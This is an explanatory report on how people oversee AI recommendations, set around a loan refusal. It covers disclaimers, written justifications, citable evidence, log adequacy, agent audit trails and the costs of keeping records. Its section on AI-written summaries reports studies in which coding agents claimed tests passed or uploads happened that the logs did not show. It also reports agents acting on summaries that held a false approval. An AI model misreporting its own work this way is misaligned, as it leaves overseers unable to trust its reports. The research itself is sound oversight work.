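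Unlike a letter, the chatbot also responded to each person's own questions, and participants had to ask at least five about each sample applicant. A printed card would have to anticipate those questions. The experiment tested only people's understanding, so it does not show whether they would then make better decisions.

Disclosing an explanation's limits may also make it less popular. Among people shown SHAP values, those who learned only the limits rated the explanation as less detailed than those who received only the short note, although both groups saw the same explanation. A lender that judged its letters by customer satisfaction might remove the sentence that kept an applicant from wasting a year saving.

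### Disclaimers and statements of doubt

The chatbot's statements were about a particular explanation, whereas most disclaimers are the same on every page. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short texts about finance, medicine and AI. The texts had no disclaimer, a disclaimer in ordinary or bold type at the end, or a banner at the top. On a five-point scale, participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them at an average of 3.40 for bold type and 3.26 for the banner, and the differences were not statistically significant.

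These ratings are weak evidence either way. People rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 even when the text had no disclaimer, so the scale was probably measuring something else. Todkar also did not test whether people rejected false information. One participant's comment is worth following up in a better study. They said the warning made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in what it said.

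A general warning gives people no clue about which recommendations are wrong. Suppose an officer would otherwise accept 100 recommendations, ten of which are wrong. If a banner on every file reading "This recommendation may be wrong" makes the officer reject one in ten, they would, on average, catch one error and reject nine correct recommendations. The banner could only help if it prompted the officer to check the files.

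Earlier experiments that Palod and colleagues summarise fit this reasoning. Bo and colleagues tried several ways of making people more careful with advice from language models. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice but did not make people's reliance more appropriate overall. Zhang and colleagues showed people the AI's confidence in each case, which is more specific than a banner. People adjusted their trust to the confidence score, but their decisions did not become more accurate, because they could not tell which answers with the same score were right.

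A model's answer can also include a statement of uncertainty. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), an earlier experiment found that people were less likely to accept wrong answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the wording. Such phrases are useful only if they appear more often in wrong answers than in correct ones. For a loan, a specific warning such as "I could not tell whether this contract is permanent" would be more useful, because the officer would know what to check.

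### Clicks and written reasons

A sign-off is meant to make the officer check the recommendation before accepting it. Even experts who know that their task is to check miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts flagged 44% of these errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors when the AI's rating was off by four points, but only 29% when it was off by two. They rarely changed their own ratings, even when they had apparently recognised a problem in the AI's.

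Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested whether people make better choices if they have to give reasons. University students wrote a short proposal for analysing data, and a language model gave each student eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers designed four of the suggestions to be flawed. These cited an invented or misapplied theory, recommended irrelevant data, misinterpreted possible results, or proposed a structure that did not suit a proposal.

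Some students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to justify each choice in writing. The main comparison covered 129 randomly assigned students.

| What students had to do | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 81% | 65% |
| Accept or reject, and write a reason | 86% | 41% |

Requiring written reasons, unlike giving a general warning, was associated with students accepting much less bad advice and no less good advice. The gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad advice grew from 16 percentage points to 45. The students received no extra information about the suggestions and improved only because they had to write something down, which makes this the most encouraging result for sign-offs.

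The table also shows that students who had to click on every suggestion still accepted almost two thirds of the flawed ones. The experiment can't show whether requiring these clicks helps, because a software error spoiled the results of a third group, who could have accepted all eight suggestions at once.

The students who wrote reasons still accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, and Tao and colleagues found many of the justifications superficial. The students were judging eight suggestions about their own work in a single class, so the benefit might fade for a credit officer who can copy the model's explanation into hundreds of files. A lender that wants sign-offs to work would have to check now and then whether its officers write real reasons.

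### Evidence that people can check

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* also reports an experiment suggesting that explanations stop people from blindly accepting wrong advice only if they make checking it easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Few explanations do this. A SHAP value of −1/2 for savings gives a credit officer nothing to look up, but "Savings of $1,000, from page 3 of the March bank statement" takes a few seconds to check.

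Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built a tool around explanations of this kind. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who did not respond to a lawsuit. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, research attorneys spend an average of about four minutes checking whether a debt collector's request for a default judgment meets more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers examined 188 cases in which the court had granted the request and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused.

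One AI assistant for case review uses language models to check each requirement, and supports each recommendation with quotes or tables highlighted in the original documents. In a controlled study, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without it. Those with the assistant were on average 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement. They gained most on requirements that involved a lot of searching through documents, where errors fell by up to 62%.

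The students without the assistant had no AI advice, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from the citations and how much from the recommendations themselves. Palod and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues separated these effects in an earlier experiment. Explanations from a language model made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

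Evidence that people can check helps them catch errors about the facts of a case. If the model misread a permanent contract as a temporary one, a link to the contract lets the officer see the mistake. The link would not reveal that the model had counted the applicant's sex against her, because nothing in her file would look wrong.

### Learning which advice to trust

People might also learn from experience when an AI system is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a language model, that argued for one of the two possible answers. In the earlier conversations, some advisors always argued for the correct answer and others always argued for the wrong one.

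When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, assistants that had been right persuaded them 67% of the time and those that had been wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. These participants had not become more careful after talking at length with an assistant that was always wrong, even though it had given them plenty of reasons for its answers.

Credit officers get very little feedback of this kind. An officer who wrongly approves a loan may find out years later, when the borrower defaults, but will probably never find out about a wrong refusal, because nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid. An officer could therefore work with a model for years without learning that it refuses too many people like the woman in the example.

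A lender could give officers some feedback by adding test files with known errors to their work, much as the EduPanel researchers planted wrong ratings, and immediately telling them which errors they had missed. The lender could also use these files to measure how often officers accept right and wrong recommendations, with and without explanations. These measurements would be better evidence of human oversight than a signature on every refusal.

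## Whether a reviewer can establish what happened from the records

If neither the credit officer nor the applicant notices an error, a reviewer may have to look for it a year later, when the officer has forgotten the case and the lender has replaced its model. By then, most of the evidence is in the records. A hash chain can show that nobody has altered them, but they may still lack the facts the reviewer needs.

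*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test for whether a log contains enough information to settle a yes-or-no question about a particular event, such as whether protected data left a company's systems. The test does not apply to general properties such as fairness, which depend on many decisions.

### Two courses of events, one log

Let $w$ be a possible course of events, $E(w)$ the log it leaves behind, and $D(w)$ the true answer to the reviewer's question. By Janssen's definition, a log answers the question if some procedure always leads from the log to the true answer. Such a procedure exists only if, for any two courses of events,

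$$E(w_1) = E(w_2) \;\Rightarrow\; D(w_1) = D(w_2)$$

A reviewer can therefore show that a log is inadequate by finding two sequences of events that would leave the same log but give different answers to the question under review.

Janssen argues that a log is adequate only if it records both the legal category of each event and the relation between events on which the answer depends. Suppose someone reads a protected file and someone sends an email outside the company. A log that records only the categories might not show whether the email contained anything from the file, while one that records only the relation might show that it did but not whether the law protects that text.

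One of Janssen's cases concerns whether a person could have intervened. An ordinary log records that a system carried out an action at 10:14. That entry would be the same whether an officer had the authority and five minutes to stop the action, or it took effect at once and only a manager could have stopped it. The log therefore also has to record who could stop the action at that moment and how long they had.

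In another case, a company has two agents. Agent A may read a "deal room" that contains confidential information, such as the price of a planned takeover. Agent B may send messages to the trading desk, which must not receive that information. The log shows that A read a file at 10:02 and B sent a message at 10:09, and the company's rules allow each action by itself. There was a breach only if B's message drew on what A had read. To find out, a reviewer needs a record of where the contents of the message came from, and labels showing that information from the deal room must not reach the trading desk.

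Even a log like this covers only the routes that the software can track. Janssen notes that it would miss information that passes through a model's internal state, a summary that no longer identifies its sources, or a person who reads one screen and types into another. A lender could have the same difficulty if it collected applicants' sex to check for discrimination but had to keep it from the agent that recommends decisions.

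Janssen claims only that these two features are necessary. A log that has both may still be incomplete or false. The argument for necessity is nearly true by definition, because it starts by assuming that an ordinary log lacks the relevant facts. Janssen acknowledges that the criterion would be trivial if the logs companies already keep contain those facts, and has designed an experiment to find out whether they do. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions about the same cases. The first would get only events, times and permissions, the second would also get the relations, and the third would get the legal categories as well. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be false or trivial in this setting. The report appeared in July 2026, before Janssen had recruited any experts, and contains no results.

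If a log fails Janssen's test, reviewers cannot settle the question from the log alone, but they may be able to settle it with other evidence. A court can ask the bank's IT department who had permission to stop an action, or call the officer as a witness.

### The log of one refusal

Suppose the lender in the example keeps this log of the refused woman's case:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:12:04 | Application 5127: stable job, no; savings, $1,000 |
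| 10:12:05 | Model 2: score 0, refusal recommended |
| 10:13:50 | Reason shown to Kim: "Savings are too low" |
| 10:14:02 | Kim clicks "accept" |

If the entries are true, they settle some of the questions a reviewer might ask, but not the most important ones.

| Question | Does this log settle it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the model was it? | Yes | |
| What reason did Kim see? | Yes | |
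| Were the inputs correct? | No | Links to her contract and bank statements |
| Did Kim have time to check? | No | The number of files waiting, any deadline, and the documents Kim opened |
| Could Kim have overruled the model? | No | Kim's permissions at 10:14 |
| Was the reason Kim saw the real one? | No | A copy of Model 2 to run again |

Kim accepted the model's recommendation 12 seconds after the reason appeared. Kim may have decided hastily, or may have already studied the file that morning. A record of the documents Kim opened would help a reviewer determine which. Permission records are less conclusive, because they show only that Kim had formal authority to overrule the model. If the lender reprimands officers who disagree with the model, Kim may not have been free to use that authority.

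No further log entry could establish whether low savings were the real reason, because that depends on what the model would have done with other inputs, and a log records only what happened. But the log identifies the model version and the inputs, so a reviewer with a copy of Model 2 can run the application again with different values. With savings of $5,500 and still no job, the score stays at 0, which shows that the reason on Kim's screen was incomplete. With the same savings and a job, the score is 1.

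The lender's log might satisfy the EU AI Act's requirement for automatic logging. But the Act also requires that effective human oversight be possible, and Janssen argues that the log could be useless as evidence of that. Janssen does not claim that the Act prescribes a particular format for logs.

### Agents at a consumer lender

Real logs can have the gaps that Janssen describes. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) reports on agents that checked the identity of applicants for an American consumer credit product. One agent coordinated others that verified documents, retrieved credit bureau data and looked up the company's policies. The company had been handling about 100 cases a day, and each typically took two to three days. With the agents, it resolved about four in five on the same day.

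In this deployment, none of the agent frameworks (software kits for building agents) produced by itself a record of each decision that was fit for a credit refusal notice, which has to give the true principal reasons. Their logs were good enough for finding bugs, but the entries for the agents' tool calls, such as a request to the credit bureau, did not include the case number. So an auditor who started from a refused applicant could not reliably find the documents and policy checks behind that refusal.

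The company solved this by requiring a case number on every tool call and changing the tools that could not accept one. Internal auditors could then use the case number to reconstruct the whole sequence of calls. An audit also found that the agents had been applying an outdated policy and asking customers for checks that were no longer needed. The system now records the version of each policy document an agent retrieves.

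Guda and colleagues also describe a program that checks the record before a decision becomes final. Each entry in a case is numbered, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence. If the record lacks the policy, the tool calls or the decision, the program sends the case to a person. This is a sensible precaution for any lender, because a record is much easier to repair before the letter goes out than a year later.

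They prove that the program approves a record exactly when five conditions hold, provided that every tool call and every use of the model goes through the logging software. One condition is that a reviewer can recover the factors behind the decision, as reported by the component that made it. If that component is a language model that reports low savings when the applicant's surname was the deciding factor, the record can meet all five conditions and still contain a false reason.

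The findings come from a single deployment, described by people who worked on it, so they do not show how common such gaps are. They also do not show that agents keep worse records than people. Before the company introduced the agents, its staff worked across several systems and wrote unstructured notes, and some cases could not be reconstructed at all.

### A checklist for recruitment

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a checklist for systems that score and rank job applicants. The checklist turns the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems into 94 items and 488 questions. Of these questions, 63 concern record-keeping. They include:

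- Do the entries allow someone to reconstruct a whole chain of events?
- Does the log contain full inputs and outputs, or only details such as times and version numbers?
- Does it record each call to an outside company's model, and what came back?
- Can the company detect attempts to change or delete entries?
- Who may read, search or export the logs?

Some of the checklist's questions cover the kind of relation that Janssen has in mind. When an employer suspends a system, for example, the log should show how much time passed between the first sign of a risk and the suspension. Another question, about what workload limits would leave people enough time to intervene, is in the part on technical documentation, so the answer would describe how the company designed the system, not how busy a recruiter was when they rejected a particular candidate.

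The employer's software supplier may be unable to answer some of the questions if it builds on another company's closed model. Under the AI Act, the documentation that the model's developer must give the supplier contains only general information, and the fuller version goes only to the authorities. The Act also requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement what further information and technical access the supplier needs. The EU's AI Office can recommend voluntary template terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues write that it has not yet published any. If an agreement does not cover access to old versions of the model, a reviewer may be unable to rerun the version that was used, even if the log records it correctly.

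Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested the checklist with users. With 488 questions, it could also produce more documentation than anyone reads.

### When an AI system summarises the log

Agents can fill a log much faster than people can read it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents and found a median of 59 actions per session. If a lender's agents took 59 actions on each application and handled 100 applications a day, they would log more than two million actions a year. A reviewer will be tempted to read an AI-written summary instead of a log that long.

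The agents in the study ended their sessions with a report on their own work. On average, a report covered about one action in eleven. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since the median report made only four claims. Claims that the log does not support are more serious. One agent reported "All tests pass" although it had run no tests, and another reported uploading its changes although the log contained no upload.

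The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report also tended to resemble the plan instead of what the agent had done. A lender's agent that planned to read an applicant's employment contract but skipped that step might therefore still report having read it.

Having another AI system check such a report is risky. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked a language model whether the logs supported claims in the reports, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had found support for 66 of the claims, but they found support for only 36. The model was therefore much too lenient, though the figures do not show how often reports are wrong in general, because the 99 claims were chosen to cover the model's different verdicts.

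Errors may also become more common as a summary covers more material. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined AI systems that write research reports from online sources. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, mistakes appeared in 3.8% of extracts from single documents and 62.0% of summaries that combined all the documents found by a search. Logs are a different kind of text, but the result is a reason to summarise cases one at a time.

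Some summaries affect what an agent does next, so a reviewer has to examine them as part of what happened. During a long task, the agent's software may replace most of the earlier history with a summary the agent has written, and the agent continues from that. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested how often these summaries contain false statements about what the agent may do. In one test, a manager approved a change and later withdrew the approval, but the summary still presented the change as approved. The agent then made the change in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral text, the agent did not make the change in any of four runs.

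Such errors were rare. On new tasks, 0.1% of one model's summaries contained a false approval and 1.2% contained a false restriction. For the other model, the rates were 1.3% and 2.4%. The true rates could be higher, because Chu's AI readers examined only summaries that a simpler program had flagged, and human readers found more errors in a sample than the AI readers did. Both models were small, so larger ones may behave differently. If a lender kept only a summary with a false approval, a reviewer would find an approval that looked valid and no record of its withdrawal. The lender should therefore keep both the summary, because the agent acted on it, and the full history, because the summary may be false.

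People also miss errors when they can see the full list of steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies using an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In one task, the log recorded that the agent had put three items in an online shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

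The display designed for the last study listed the requirements of each task and linked them to the relevant steps. Participants judged 77% of the agent's answers correctly with this display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference of only two judgements out of 48. They found errors faster with the new display, but when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). Several participants also worried about sources the agent had never consulted, which a list of its actions cannot show.

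*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports similar overconfidence among 36 people who supervised a coding agent. They were often very sure of their judgement while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

A summary is safer if the reviewer uses it as an index to the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each claim about a result to the action that verified it, and marking claims that no action verified. If a summary of the refused woman's case included the claim "income confirmed", the reviewer could then see whether the agent had opened her bank statements. If every log entry carries a case number, the log of a single refusal may be short enough to read without a summary.

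### What record-keeping costs

To find out whether Kim had time to check the file, a reviewer needs to know when Kim opened each document and how many other files were waiting. Kim's manager could use the same records to punish slow work. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) examines such side effects. The title refers to organisations reshaping people's work in order to record it, and to the further changes that follow.

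The survey covered 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. They were recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants, from an initial group of 400 professionals with software development experience. They came from 21 countries and many industries, and most had no more than five years of experience.

| Answer | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Their organisation records information about its system automatically | 87% |
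| It also keeps records by hand | 47% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| It keeps records to comply with laws or regulations | 31% |
| Staff have resisted or evaded record-keeping | 23% |
| It has to record information it would prefer not to record | 16% |
| It has found problems in its records, such as missing details | 16% |

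Most participants did not regard record-keeping as harmful. Of the 58 who thought it had changed their organisation, 50 considered the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful with customers' details. Others said staff had become depressed or less focused, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling".

Resistance can make the records unreliable. One participant knew of people who changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. An append-only log would preserve both changes, as long as the software recorded every edit. People who adapt to what the log measures are harder to detect. Chappidi and colleagues describe "coffee badging", in which employees who have to work at the office scan their badge, stay briefly and leave. If Kim learns that the lender counts 12 seconds as too short, Kim can open the file, wait two minutes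 and click "accept" without reading it.

The survey relied on participants' reports about their own organisations and did not compare workplaces with and without detailed records. It is good evidence that these problems occur, but weak evidence of how often they occur at lenders.

Records also create privacy risks for applicants, whose bank statements may end up in the logs. Among the participants, 41% said their organisation recorded information about the system's users, but only 18% were concerned that someone might reuse their records for another purpose. Detailed logging takes storage space and can slow a system down. Chappidi and colleagues cite earlier work in which mobile apps generated gigabytes of audit data within minutes. Logging software can also introduce security flaws, such as the serious vulnerability found in the widely used program Log4j in 2021.

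### Keeping less and restricting access

Chappidi and colleagues point to three principles of data protection law that limit these drawbacks. An organisation should use records only for the purpose it collected them for, collect no more than that purpose requires, and delete them when it no longer needs them. They also suggest policies that limit the monitoring of staff through accountability records.

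Collecting less doesn't necessarily leave the reviewer worse off. Janssen predicts that additional entries will help less and less if they still lack legal categories and relations. In the refused woman's case, one entry showing Kim's permissions would help the reviewer more than a recording of all Kim's mouse movements.

The lender could also give people different levels of access. Kim's manager might see only weekly totals for the whole team. An internal reviewer investigating the woman's complaint could open her case log, including Kim's timings, and a court or regulator could also obtain the original documents and the saved model. The lender should record every use of this access, or a manager could look up Kim's timings unnoticed.

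A company can also keep personal details apart from the rest of the record. The one that Guda and colleagues describe extracts only the fields it needs from a customer's documents, and it removes personal details or replaces them with codes before passing the fields to the model. The key to the codes never leaves the company's systems. The model cannot decide cases that depend on information outside the extracted fields, so a person has to handle them.

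The hardest decision is when to delete records. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but an applicant may not suspect discrimination until she compares her refusal with other people's. A lender could keep the full record until the period for legal claims ends, then delete her documents.

Deleting data to protect people can also prevent reviewers from finding out whether a system treats those people fairly. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British police force's face recognition system, which deleted the images of people it did not recognise. This protected their privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was biased. If the lender deleted the records of everyone it refused, a reviewer could not check whether it had turned down women more often than men with similar finances.
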